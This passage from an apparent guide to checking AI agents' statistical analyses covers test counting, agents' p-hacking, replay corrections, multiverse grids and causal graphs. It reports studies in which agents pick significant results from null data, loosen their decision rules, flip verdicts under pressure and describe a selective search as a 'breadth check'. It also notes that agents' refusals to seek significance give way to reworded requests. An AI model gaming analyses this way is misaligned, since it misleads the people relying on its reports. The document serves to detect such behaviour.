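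| Rank | Limit | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | **0.0035** | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.0017 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.038 | 0.0016 |
| 4 | 0.0033 | 0.062 | **0.0035** |
| 5 | 0.0042 | 0.081 | 0.0041 |

Log A has three p-values below 0.05, the number expected by chance, and none is within its limit. In log B, the supplement result is slightly over its own limit but remains significant because the fifth-smallest p-value is within its limit. In general, the supplement finding remains significant if at least five of the 60 p-values are at or below 0.0042, or six are at or below 0.0050, or ten are at or below 0.0083, and so on.

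This dependence on the other results creates a loophole. Suppose the agent in log A also tested whether age, smoking, high blood pressure and diabetes are associated with heart disease, and got tiny p-values for all four. The supplement would now be fifth on a list of 64, with a limit of 0.0039, and it would pass even though its own p-value is the same. The person checking the claim should leave out tests of things everybody already knew.

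Benjamini-Hochberg suits a shortlist of results for further study, where a few false leads do little harm. For a single claim that people might act on, such as by taking a supplement, Bonferroni is safer.

### How many tests to count

Both corrections depend on the number of tests, and the agent's count may be far too low. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. It examined all the pairwise correlations, compared groups and reported the strongest result, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). A Bonferroni correction for only three tests would raise that p-value above 0.05, and a dataset with ten variables has 45 pairs to test.

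A useful rule is to count every comparison that could have become the headline finding if it had come out differently, including those the agent dropped after a glance at the data. Suppose the supplement agent first printed the rate of heart disease for 200 survey answers and then ran models only on the 60 with the largest gaps. The correct count is 200, which makes the Bonferroni p-value 0.70. Comparisons shown in plots and correlation tables count for the same reason. A script that crashed before showing a result doesn't count, and neither does a check for duplicate rows. If someone launched several runs and kept one, the tests in the discarded runs count too.

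An agent's plan isn't a reliable source for the number of tests either. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two agents each test 20 times whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code's plans implied about 20 statistical models per run, but it ran 53 on average, and every run exceeded its plan. Codex planned about 19 and ran 18 on average, but individual runs ranged from two to 58. Human teams given the same task also ran 1.8 times as many models as they planned.

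Agents sometimes correct for the number of tests themselves. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) found that this doesn't solve the problem, because the agents see the data before deciding which tests to count. An agent that looks at 18 outcomes, picks the three most promising and corrects for three tests has left the other 15 out of the count.

Tests in a log are rarely independent. Many of the 60 may be versions of one analysis with slightly different adjustments, so their p-values will rise and fall together. Bonferroni remains valid but becomes too strict. If all 60 tests were nearly identical, the chance of a false finding without correction would be close to 5%, compared with 95% for independent tests. Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate under the common kinds of positive dependence. A version that works for any kind of dependence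 divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/60, or about 4.7.

Since the agent has saved its code, there is a more precise option:

1. Shuffle the heart disease column so that each adult gets a random other adult's diagnosis.
2. Run all 60 saved analyses on the shuffled data and note the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. Calculate how often the smallest p-value was 0.0035 or less.

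That share is the corrected p-value, which would be about 0.19 for independent tests and lower for overlapping ones. The method works as described if heart disease was the outcome in every analysis. It also treats the 60 analyses as fixed, although the agent might have written different ones if the early results had differed.

### Whether agents p-hack

Gunsilius and colleagues tested this on simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each dataset had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, measured twice. The agents had to find a compelling and defensible result for a team planning its next study, and could choose the outcome, the sample and the details of the model.

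| Agent's model | Share of datasets with a reported p-value of 0.05 or less |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

An analyst who chose one test in advance would get a false positive 5% of the time. Someone who tested all 18 outcome measures once and reported the best would get one at most about 60% of the time if the measures were independent. GPT-6-Luna's rate is higher than that, so it must also have searched through subgroups or different statistical models. The individual analyses were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran analysis programs that GPT-6-Luna had written in a related experiment on new data with no effect, each program gave a false positive only 4% to 6% of the time. The high false positive rate therefore came from the agent's choice among valid tests.

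Agents report far fewer false positives when they have fewer choices. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) let eleven language models revise an analysis of a randomized experiment over ten rounds. The models saw the estimated effect after each round, but they could change only which background variables they adjusted for. When there was no true effect, they still reported one 11.1% of the time. Their first analyses, chosen before they had seen any results, had a false positive rate of 7.5%, so the search added less than four percentage points. Fixing the outcome and the sample probably explains much of the gap between this 11% and the 98% in Gunsilius and colleagues, though the two studies also used different models and instructions.

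He and colleagues also tried revealing the data in batches. The agent had to commit to its analysis of each batch before seeing the results, and could use them only to improve its analysis of later batches. This brought the rate down to 6.8% and still used all the data.

The wording of a request matters, although the evidence on this is changing quickly. In the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with opposite beliefs reached opposite conclusions. Gunsilius and colleagues got a similar result with that model, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. However, GPT-6-Luna is also the model that found a significant effect in nearly every empty dataset. Newer agents may ignore a stated political belief and still search for significance when someone wants a striking result.

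Direct pressure has also led agents to p-hack. According to He and colleagues, Asher and colleagues (2026) show that agents' safeguards against seeking significance fail when the request is reframed. Miao and colleagues summarise two experiments of this kind and report that explicit prompting inflated the estimates, whereas standard or one-sided framing shifted them only modestly. A refusal in the trace is therefore only weak evidence that the agent did not p-hack if a differently worded request appears later.

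More capable models may not p-hack less. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested fourteen models on simulated data about hospital mergers, where the true effect was known. The models that were most accurate under neutral instructions were often the ones whose conclusions moved most when the task included a hint about the desired answer. Gunsilius and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 p-hacked less than the weaker Claude Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-6.1-Sol less than the weaker GPT-6-Luna. With so few models and such different tasks, we can't infer much about an agent's p-hacking from its general ability.

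Reading the trace in order is better. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the two groups of agents had nearly identical results in the first of ten rounds. The gap grew as the agents decided what to try next, and grew again when they picked a final analysis. The reader should check whether the agent changed the outcome or sample after a disappointing result, and whether it stopped soon after a pleasing one. The agent's own explanation deserves less weight. In one run, GPT-6-Luna described its search through six outcomes as a "breadth check", then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate".

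### Checking the verdict against a rule

An agent can also change its conclusions without changing its estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their immigration experiment with instructions to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| Measure | Neutral instructions | Instructions to favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: significant estimates in the expected direction | 18.7% | 26.0% |
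| Claude Code: runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: significant estimates in the expected direction | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Codex: runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Code: plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Code: conclusions that quoted such a rule | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but its verdicts nearly reversed. A reader who looked only at the estimates or only at the conclusion would have missed this.

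Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. A typical rule might count the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule in the plan reported support, compared with two of the nine without one. Under pressure, 12 runs had no rule, but 18 reported support, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have reported support too. A few of those eight had loosened the rule. One required only that 16 of 18 estimates point in the expected direction, whether or not they were significant. This is a weak standard because estimates from the same data tend to point the same way.

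A person or a simple program, rather than the agent, should therefore apply the written rule to the numbers in the output files and record the verdict before reading the agent's conclusion. For the supplement, the rule might require the whole confidence interval to be below 1 after correction for 60 tests. The uncorrected interval, 0.62 to 0.91, would pass, but the Bonferroni interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.04, so the verdict is "not supported".

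### Replaying the agent

Counting tests is difficult partly because nobody knows which analyses the agent would have run on slightly different data. Gunsilius and colleagues avoid the count by running the agent again. Their method compares how often the agent picks the same analysis when it looks good with how often it picks it when it doesn't:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, each perhaps a tenth of the full size.
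2. Run the code of the reported analysis on each one.
3. Sort the subsamples into those where the p-value is at least as small as the reported one and those where it is larger.
4. Give the agent its original instructions and a subsample from each group, many times over, with no memory of earlier runs.
5. Record how often it chooses the reported analysis in each group.

If u is the reported p-value, a is the share of replays that choose the analysis when it looks good, and b is the share when it doesn't, then:

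- corrected p-value = u × a ÷ (u × a + (1 − u) × b)

If a and b are equal, the agent's choice didn't depend on the result, and the p-value stays the same. Suppose the supplement agent chose its reported analysis in 10% of the favourable subsamples and 0.5% of the others. The corrected p-value would be (0.0035 × 0.10) ÷ (0.0035 × 0.10 + 0.9965 × 0.005), or about 0.066, which is about 19 times the original.

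The median correction for GPT-6-Luna in the simulated trials was also a factor of 19, and it reduced the false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. The correction was much milder in the run with six outcomes, where it raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. A Bonferroni correction would have given 0.074, which is probably too strict because the six outcomes overlapped and the agent often chose the same one.

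The method can also find no evidence of p-hacking. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6-Luna chose its reported analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such difference, and wrote that it had looked at about 30 results and wouldn't lead with the smallest p-value. But it reported significant effects in 74% of the simulated trials, so a clean result on one task doesn't guarantee one on another.

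Replaying is expensive. The most accurate version in the simulated trials used 640 replays per claim, which would cost about $1,075 at the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid. The method also provides little information if the agent almost never makes the same choice twice. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, none of the 640 replays chose the original analysis. The method assumes that the agent chooses among analyses in the same way on small samples as on the full data, and that the person wrote the instructions without having looked at the results.

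The replay method also loses power. When the programme had a real effect that a planned test would detect 79% of the time, the replay method detected an effect in only about half of the datasets. With a larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%. Replaying can recover some information from an unplanned search, but a preregistered test on held-back data uses fewer resources and misses fewer real effects.

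### Whether the test was valid in the first place

All of these corrections assume that each p-value is valid on its own. If an agent uses the wrong test and gets 0.00001 when the right test would give 0.2, the result will easily pass a Bonferroni correction.

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 problems for measuring how often this happens. Each problem gives the agent a question and a dataset from economics, biology or medicine. The agent has to choose a test, run it and decide whether the result is significant at 0.05. The researchers ran the original analyses to get the answers, which experts checked. About half the problems count as hard because they require a specialised method or contain planted faults in the data.

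The same team trained a small open model, Fisher-R1, to do better. They trained it first on analyses written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then on simulated datasets with known answers, where it scored higher the closer its p-value was to the right one. The table shows the average success rate for a single attempt. A p-value counts as "close" only if the decision is also right.

| Model | Easy: right decision | Easy: close p-value | Hard: right decision | Hard: close p-value |
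|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 65% | 58% | 31% |
| Fisher-R1 before training | 79% | 41% | 52% | 24% |
| Fisher-R1 after training | 87% | 64% | 66% | 33% |

The decision is yes or no, so 58% is not far above what guessing might achieve. In one example, GPT-5.4 was testing whether tumours with more mutations differ in purity. It identified a few extreme values but still ran an ordinary linear regression, and those values produced a highly significant result. A rank-based test, which extreme values can't dominate, gave no significant result.

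Training helped, but even the trained model's p-value was far from the reference answer on two thirds of the hard problems. Some of the improvement came from fewer operational failures. In a smaller version of the model, these fell from 44% to 8%, while errors in choosing the method fell only from 12% to 7%. P-Bench gives the agent one hypothesis at a time, so it doesn't test whether agents correct for multiple comparisons.

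Newer models may choose tests more reliably than GPT-5.4. In the minimum wage example, an AI reviewer judged 98.5% of GPT-6-Luna's analyses methodologically sound, but the agent still favoured significant results. A person therefore has to ask separately whether the test suited the data and why the agent reported that test.

The test for the supplement is easy to check because, with thousands of adults and hundreds of cases, standard methods for comparing two proportions all give about the same p-value, as long as the survey sampled people independently. If it sampled whole households or neighbourhoods, the analysis has to account for that, and the correct p-value may be larger.

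### Selection through AI-made labels

As with the food diaries, the search can happen before any test, while a language model is turning text into data. Thomas and colleagues cite Baumann and colleagues (2025) on this risk. Someone who tries 20 prompts for labelling medical notes and runs 60 analyses on each set of labels has 1,200 results to choose from. If the trace starts with the final set of labels, it will show only 60 of them.

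Wrong labels can also create an effect that no correction for multiple tests will remove. Suppose the supplement survey had no question about heart disease, and the agent used a model to find cases in doctors' notes. In truth, 224 of the 2,800 users and 224 of the 2,800 non-users have the disease. The notes on supplement users mention more healthy habits, so the model misses a quarter of their cases. It finds 168 cases among users and 224 among non-users, so the risk ratio is 0.75. A larger survey would make the p-value smaller and the false finding more convincing.

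To catch this, a person should label random samples of users' and non-users' notes by hand, without seeing the model's answers. In 400 notes from each group, the person would find about 32 cases. The model would have missed about eight of the users' cases and none of the non-users'. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal the problem, since eight errors in 800 notes is 99% accuracy. Along with the analyses, the trace should include every labelling prompt, even those that the agent or its user tried and dropped.

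### What a collection of p-values can reveal

When there is no effect and no selection, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real effects push them towards zero. P-hacking can leave a cluster just below 0.05, because people and agents may stop searching once they get a p-value under that threshold. Gunsilius and colleagues found such a cluster in nearly 3,000 replays on the minimum wage data. Journals that reject null results can produce a similar pattern in published papers, but no journal was involved in these replays.

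This kind of evidence needs many p-values, because a single value, whether 0.049 or 0.0035, doesn't prove that p-hacking did or didn't occur. A post listed in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) is about whether the agents in the APE project p-hack. Its writer extracted 651 of their papers and sent them to OpenAI for analysis, mainly to study the papers' rhetoric. Rhetoric can't show whether the agents p-hack, because a persuasive paper can report either honest or selective analysis.

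The papers' p-values could answer it only partly, because selection doesn't always leave a cluster below 0.05. An agent that runs all its tests and then picks the smallest p-value will often report one far below the threshold. The table compares three large collections of significant results:

| Source of the significant results | Share with p below 0.01 |
|---|---|
| No effect, one planned test per paper | 20% |
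| No effect, best of 60 independent tests per paper | 47% |
| Real effect, one planned test per paper with 80% power | 74% |

Every finding in the middle row is false, but the p-values don't cluster near 0.05. They look much like p-values from low-powered studies of real effects, so someone who had only the papers could easily find them reassuring.

The p-values in a complete log are more informative than the reported ones alone, because they include the results that the agent left out. If the 60 p-values in the supplement trace are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about three below 0.05, the results as a whole look like chance. A surplus of very small p-values suggests that some associations are real, but it can't show that they are causal, because the exercise habits that could explain the supplement result would also produce small p-values.

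## Repeating the analysis under other defensible choices

An agent can run one analysis, report it honestly and still leave readers too confident in the result. Another careful analyst might have cleaned the data differently, or adjusted for something else, and reached a different answer. P-values and confidence intervals reflect only how much a result would vary if someone drew a new sample and analysed it the same way. To find out how much the result depends on these choices, someone has to run the other analyses.

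### What human teams found in the same data

Researchers first measured how much results depend on analysts' choices by studying human teams. In a 2018 study described by Bertran and colleagues, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they are, and nine didn't. In 2022, Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams test one hypothesis about immigration and social policy, and the teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The teams' observable characteristics explained only 4% of the variation in their results, according to *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026).

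Menkveld and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams six hypotheses about financial markets to test. The estimates differed between teams by about as much as the ordinary statistical uncertainty within a single analysis, and Menkveld and colleagues called this extra uncertainty "nonstandard errors". Several rounds of feedback reduced it by 47%. The project took roughly 27 years' worth of work, so few researchers can repeat it.

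In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy (2025) had 146 teams estimate the effect of a policy three times, with less freedom each time. When the teams could choose almost everything, the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. This range rose slightly to 4.0 points when the teams had to use a shared research design, and fell to 2.4 points when they were also given already cleaned data. Anyone reviewing an agent's work should therefore check the cleaning code as closely as the final model.

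### Building a grid for the supplement claim

In a multiverse analysis, one person or agent runs many defensible specifications and reports the whole spread of results. It takes five steps:

1. Write down the estimand, so that every specification answers the same question.
2. List the choices that an analyst has to make and the defensible options for each.
3. Remove invalid options and duplicates, and record the reasons.
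4. Run every remaining combination.
5. Report all the results, sorted by size.

The first three steps have to come before anyone sees the new results. Otherwise, the person can p-hack the grid by leaving out options that give unwelcome answers. The 60 analyses in the supplement agent's trace can't replace the grid, because they cover only the options the agent thought of and may address other questions.

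Suppose the survey recorded exercise, heart medication and how often people take the supplement. The person checking the claim varies three choices with two options each, which makes eight specifications. The numbers in the table are invented, and the agent's reported analysis is in the second row.

| Who counts as a user | What counts as heart disease | Adjusted for exercise | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
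|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users only | Diagnosis | No | 0.70 | 0.54 to 0.89 |
| Anyone who takes it | Diagnosis | No | 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| Daily users only | Diagnosis or medication | No | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| Anyone who takes it | Diagnosis or medication | No | 0.79 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| Daily users only | Diagnosis | Yes | 0.98 | 0.74 to 1.29 |
| Anyone who takes it | Diagnosis | Yes | 1.00 | 0.81 to 1.24 |
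| Anyone who takes it | Diagnosis or medication | Yes | 1.01 | 0.84 to 1.23 |
| Daily users only | Diagnosis or medication | Yes | 1.04 | 0.81 to 1.32 |

A specification curve is a graph of a table like this one. The estimates and their intervals run across the top from smallest to largest, and marks underneath show which options produced each estimate. The reader finds where the conclusion changes and checks which marks change with it. Here, the association is significant in all four specifications that leave out exercise and in none of the four that include it, while the other two choices make little difference.

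*When AI Analysts Disagree* measures this with the invalidation rate. For each choice, the rate compares how often the conclusion holds under the different options. It is 100 percentage points for exercise (100% against 0%) and zero for each of the other two choices (50% against 50%).

Averaging the eight results would be a mistake. The average, 0.88, suggests a modest benefit, but no specification gave a result near that number. If exercise confounds the comparison, the first four rows are biased, and so is an average that includes them. The average also depends on how many versions of each analysis someone includes. Adding eight more specifications that leave out exercise, each with a ratio near 0.75, would lower the average to about 0.82 and raise the share of specifications that support the claim from half to three quarters, even though the supplement's effect would be the same.

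### Running thousands of AI analysts

Agents can do the work that made the human studies so expensive. Bertran and colleagues ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets: the football data, a randomized trial of whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and the American survey on television news and political views. They used four language models and five sets of instructions, which ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. Another model then read the full record of each run and excluded runs with serious faults, such as invented results or the wrong estimand. About 67% passed. The table shows how many failed under each set of instructions, for all four models together and for two of them.

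| Instruction | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis is implausible | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Neutral | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| The hypothesis is plausible | 22% | 3% | 31% |
| Look for support within normal practice | 53% | 41% | 82% |
| Search as a p-hacker would | 57% | 48% | 84% |

The auditor detected many of the more aggressive searches, but 43% of the runs with p-hacking instructions still passed. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the low failure rates for that model's runs may partly reflect leniency towards its own style.

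The instructions strongly affected the conclusions. Between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 points for the programming trial. Excluding the failed runs narrowed such differences but didn't remove them. The largest gap came from a randomized trial. Randomization protects a comparison from confounding, but it doesn't stop an analyst from choosing among ways to analyse the results.

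Bertran and colleagues also used AI analysts to test how much a written method leaves open. They gave the analysts the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them fill in the rest. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the undocumented details didn't matter much in that case. The same test would work on an agent's report. If fresh agents follow its methods section and get widely different results, the section leaves out something important.

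A prepared list of choices can also miss one that affects the conclusion. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their runs didn't fit their fixed categories, and that in one example a decision outside the categories changed the conclusion. So it helps to let some agents analyse the data freely before settling the grid, and to check their code for unlisted choices.

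### Comparing a result with the analyses an agent could have run

In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposing beliefs worked on immigration and three other questions: whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health and whether gut bacteria affect body weight. On all four, the two groups reported different results from the same data. For immigration, the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship.

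Reviewers couldn't reliably separate good analyses from bad ones. Both the AI reviewer and the human experts passed most reports, but individual experts often disagreed, and the AI reviewer's verdict matched the human majority on only 28 of 40 reports. The high pass rates show that any faults weren't obvious, but they are weaker evidence that all the analyses were sound.

Miao and colleagues therefore propose judging a result by its position among the other analyses that someone could have reported. Their procedure, called Agentic Bootstrap, works as follows:

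1. A language model writes short descriptions of researchers who expect opposite results, and one of a researcher with no stated view.
2. Several agents analyse the data in each role and log every specification they fit.
3. An AI reviewer discards specifications with major errors.
4. The remaining results form the reference distribution.
5. The person checking the claim calculates how far out in this distribution the reported result lies.

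The last step gives the m-value (short for multiverse value):

- m = 2 × the smaller of two shares: the share of results at or below the reported one, and the share at or above it

In the supplement grid, two of the eight results are at or below 0.75 and seven are at or above it. The m-value is 2 × 2/8, or 0.5, so the agent's result is fairly typical of the grid. An m-value below 0.05 would place the result among the most extreme 5%.

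For the immigration question, the agents produced over 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed review. About 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the results ran from strongly significant negative effects to significant positive ones, a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. The whole exercise cost about $100.

The choice of immigration measure had the largest influence on the direction of the result. Specifications that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that used the number arriving tended to give positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration belief chose arrivals more often. The two measures are different quantities, so part of the apparent disagreement is about which question to answer. But similar gaps appeared when Miao and colleagues made every agent estimate the same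 quantity, so this doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human teams. If the teams' results were typical of the reference distribution, 5% should have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 17% for the agents. Miao and colleagues read this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. That is plausible, but about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, so some results may look extreme because people and agents use different methods.

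Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on how the reference distribution is built, and that a result's position in that distribution doesn't show whether the data provide good evidence against the null hypothesis. Miao and colleagues acknowledge the first problem. When they rebuilt the distribution with another company's model, 93% of the human results kept the same classification as extreme or not extreme. This is reassuring about the choice of model, although two models can still miss the same things.

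A more basic problem is that the most common answer may be wrong. Suppose agents produce 100 specifications for the supplement, and only two adjust for exercise. Those two give ratios of about 1, and the other 98 give ratios between 0.70 and 0.80. The agent's 0.75 would have an m-value near 1, and the two better analyses would have m-values of 0.04 or less. Because a better analysis can have an extreme m-value, such a value is a poor reason to reject an analysis, though it is a good reason to ask why someone chose it.

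### Why agents disagree, and why they sometimes agree

Gao and Xiao's stock-trading experiment with 150 agents used records for a large American share fund from 2015 to 2024. On several of the six questions, a single choice explained most of the disagreement. Asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found that it rose by about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it fell by almost 5% a year. This choice accounted for 95% of the variation. Both groups were right. The fund's price had roughly doubled, so dollar volume could rise while the number of shares traded fell, and the instructions hadn't specified which to measure.

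A choice can explain most of the variation in estimates without changing the conclusion. When 150 agents estimated how the gap between buying and selling prices had changed, whether they used logarithms explained 88% of the variation. Yet all of them found that the gap had shrunk, and the middle half of their estimates spanned less than half a percentage point a year. The person checking a claim should therefore ask whether a choice changes the conclusion before asking how much of the variation it explains.

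Agents running on different models also tend to make different choices. To measure market efficiency, 87 of the 100 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one kind of statistic, while all 50 running on Claude Opus 4.6 chose another. Someone who ran only Opus would have seen perfect agreement on this choice and might have concluded that no other option was reasonable. All 150 agents also fitted straight-line trends, whereas 58% of the human teams in the study by Menkveld and colleagues calculated relative changes from one period to the next. The agents' instructions may have encouraged the trend approach.

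The agents then received written reviews from other AI models. Many revised their work, and 42% changed a measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. In the next round, they read the five top-rated reports. For price impact (how much trading moves the price), the share of agents using the most popular measure rose from 56% to 99%, and the range covering the middle half of the estimates shrank by 80%.

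The agents' changes in how they measured volume suggest that much of this was imitation. The top-rated reports differed on how to measure it, and after reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. There was no new evidence about volume, and the overall spread didn't shrink. Agreement between agents is therefore informative only if they worked separately. Gao and Xiao had to isolate their agents because some had looked at each other's files in trial runs.

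### AI systems and human economists on one task

In a Federal Reserve working paper, Serafin Grundl compared three AI systems with 146 human teams on the task that Huntington-Klein and colleagues had used. The task was to estimate how eligibility for DACA, a US programme for immigrants who arrived as children, affects full-time work (RM Compare, *When AI Beats Economists*, 2026). According to Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, the typical AI and human estimates were similar. The AI estimates also varied a good deal between runs, but the human ones included more extreme values.

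Three AI models then compared the submissions in 300 groups, each with one human entry and one from each AI system. All three ranked the human researchers last on average. Two of the reviewers had also produced submissions, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had not, and it gave the same order. Bias towards a model's own work therefore can't explain the whole ranking, though AI reviewers may all be biased towards the way AI systems write and code.

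Nobody knows the true effect of DACA eligibility, so the comparison can't show which estimates were more accurate. The narrower spread may mean the agents made fewer mistakes. It may also mean they considered fewer options, as Gao and Xiao's agents did.

### Who decides what is defensible

The repeated analysis depends on which specifications are on the list. Bad specifications can make a sound result look fragile, while a list that is too short can hide fragility. *When AI Analysts Disagree* describes a way to make the choice of specifications more transparent. One agent lists the possible choices for a published paper, a second grades each option, a third runs the approved grid and a fourth reviews the code. Each approved option must make theoretical sense, be statistically valid and add something that the others don't. The second agent also picks the significance test before the third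 runs the grid.

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applies similar rules to 324 papers. The agents that rebuild the data are not allowed to test the treatment's effect on any outcome, and no agent is allowed to read earlier critiques of the paper being reanalyzed. These restrictions make it harder for an agent to design a grid around an expected answer.

The earlier study covered ten papers and cost $28 to $96 per paper. The agents listed 1,857 options across all ten papers and graded only about half as clearly valid. The table shows five of the papers. In the fourth column, a specification counts only if its result is in the same direction as the published result and has a p-value below 0.05.

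| Paper | Specifications | Same direction | Same direction and significant | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | The definition of the outcome |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Units in the same area counted as independent |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Already-treated units used for comparison |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | The choice of significance test |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | An apparent effect before the treatment |

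Paper A held up fairly well. Every specification gave an effect in the same direction, although the typical effect was about half the published size. Low power can produce a low figure in the fourth column even when a finding is true.

The results can depend heavily on the grader's judgement. For Paper H, the first model chose a test under which none of the specifications was significant, while a model from a second company chose one under which 38% were. On another paper, the second model never proposed adjusting for a trend that began before the treatment. The conclusion held in 46% of its specifications, compared with 10% of the first model's, which all included that adjustment. Over all ten papers, the two models agreed on 66% of the options they had both listed and on six of the ten overall verdicts.

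Lists of alternative choices from several models are better than a list from one, and someone who knows the subject should add to them. That person should also decide whether disputed choices are defensible before seeing the results, and give a reason for each decision. An agent's assurance that its result is robust isn't enough. In five of the ten papers, the human authors had made a specific robustness claim that their own data didn't support.

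Even a well-designed grid can't correct a bias that all of its specifications share. For Paper J, 91 specifications, nearly half of the total, gave a significant result in the published direction. But 90 of those 91 also showed an effect before the treatment had happened. Whatever produced that early difference could have produced the later one too.

The supplement grid would have the same weakness if the survey had no question about exercise, because only the first four rows would exist and all four would support the claim.

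### Reporting a claim that depends on one choice

When the direction or significance of a result depends on one choice, that choice belongs next to the headline result, with the estimates under each option. A sentence such as "results were sensitive to some specifications" tells readers too little. For the supplement, a fair summary might read:

> Supplement users had less heart disease than non-users (risk ratio 0.75, 95% interval 0.62 to 0.91). The difference disappeared after we adjusted for exercise (1.00, 0.81 to 1.24). Changing the definition of a user or of heart disease did not change either conclusion. We prefer the adjusted result because people who exercise are more likely to take the supplement and less likely to develop heart disease. These data do not show that the supplement prevents heart disease.

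The reason for preferring one option has to come from knowledge of the subject, not from the grid. For example, if the supplement worked by giving people more energy to exercise, adjusting for exercise would hide part of its real effect, and the unadjusted result could be closer to the truth.

Sometimes the choice changes the question, as it did with trading volume. The report should then give separate answers for dollars and shares. If the options address the same question and nobody can give a good reason to prefer one, the report should leave the direction open and describe what new information would settle it. For the supplement, that might be a survey asking when people started taking it and how much they exercised before then.

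## Judging whether the study design supports a causal reading

In the supplement grid, the conclusion depended on whether the analyst adjusted for exercise. The data alone can't show whether that adjustment is right, because different causes can produce the same numbers. Someone has to work out what influences what, then check whether the design separates the supplement's effect from the effects of other differences between users and non-users. The identification strategy is the feature of the design meant to do this, together with its assumptions.

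### Causal graphs and the back-door rule

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. A graph for the supplement might contain three routes between taking it and having heart disease:

| Route | Middle variable | Adjust for it? |
|---|---|---|
| supplement ← health-consciousness → heart disease | Confounder: it influences both | Yes |
| supplement → blood pressure → heart disease | Mediator: the supplement works through it | No, because this hides part of the effect |
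| supplement → check-up ← heart disease | Collider: both influence it | No, because this creates a false association |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a rule for choosing adjustments from such a graph. A back-door path is a route between the supposed cause and the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the cause. The adjustments are sufficient if they close every back-door path and include nothing that the cause affects. To apply the rule:

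1. List every back-door path.
2. Cross out those that contain a collider, since they are closed as long as nobody adjusts for the collider or its effects.
3. For each remaining path, choose a variable on it to adjust for.
4. Check that the supplement couldn't have changed any of the chosen variables, and that none of them is a collider on another path.

If an open path has no measured variable on it, adjustment can't remove all the confounding. The arrows an agent leaves out of its graph deserve the most attention, because each missing arrow is a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another.

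In the graph above, the only back-door path runs through health-consciousness. Suppose that 80% of users and 40% of non-users are health-conscious, and that health-conscious people have a risk of 5% instead of 10%, the same figures as for exercise in the first example. Adjusting for health-consciousness then removes the whole association.

But no survey measures health-consciousness directly. Suppose this one asks only whether people exercise, and 75% of health-conscious people say yes, compared with 25% of other people.

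| Answer | Users: cases / adults | Non-users: cases / adults | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
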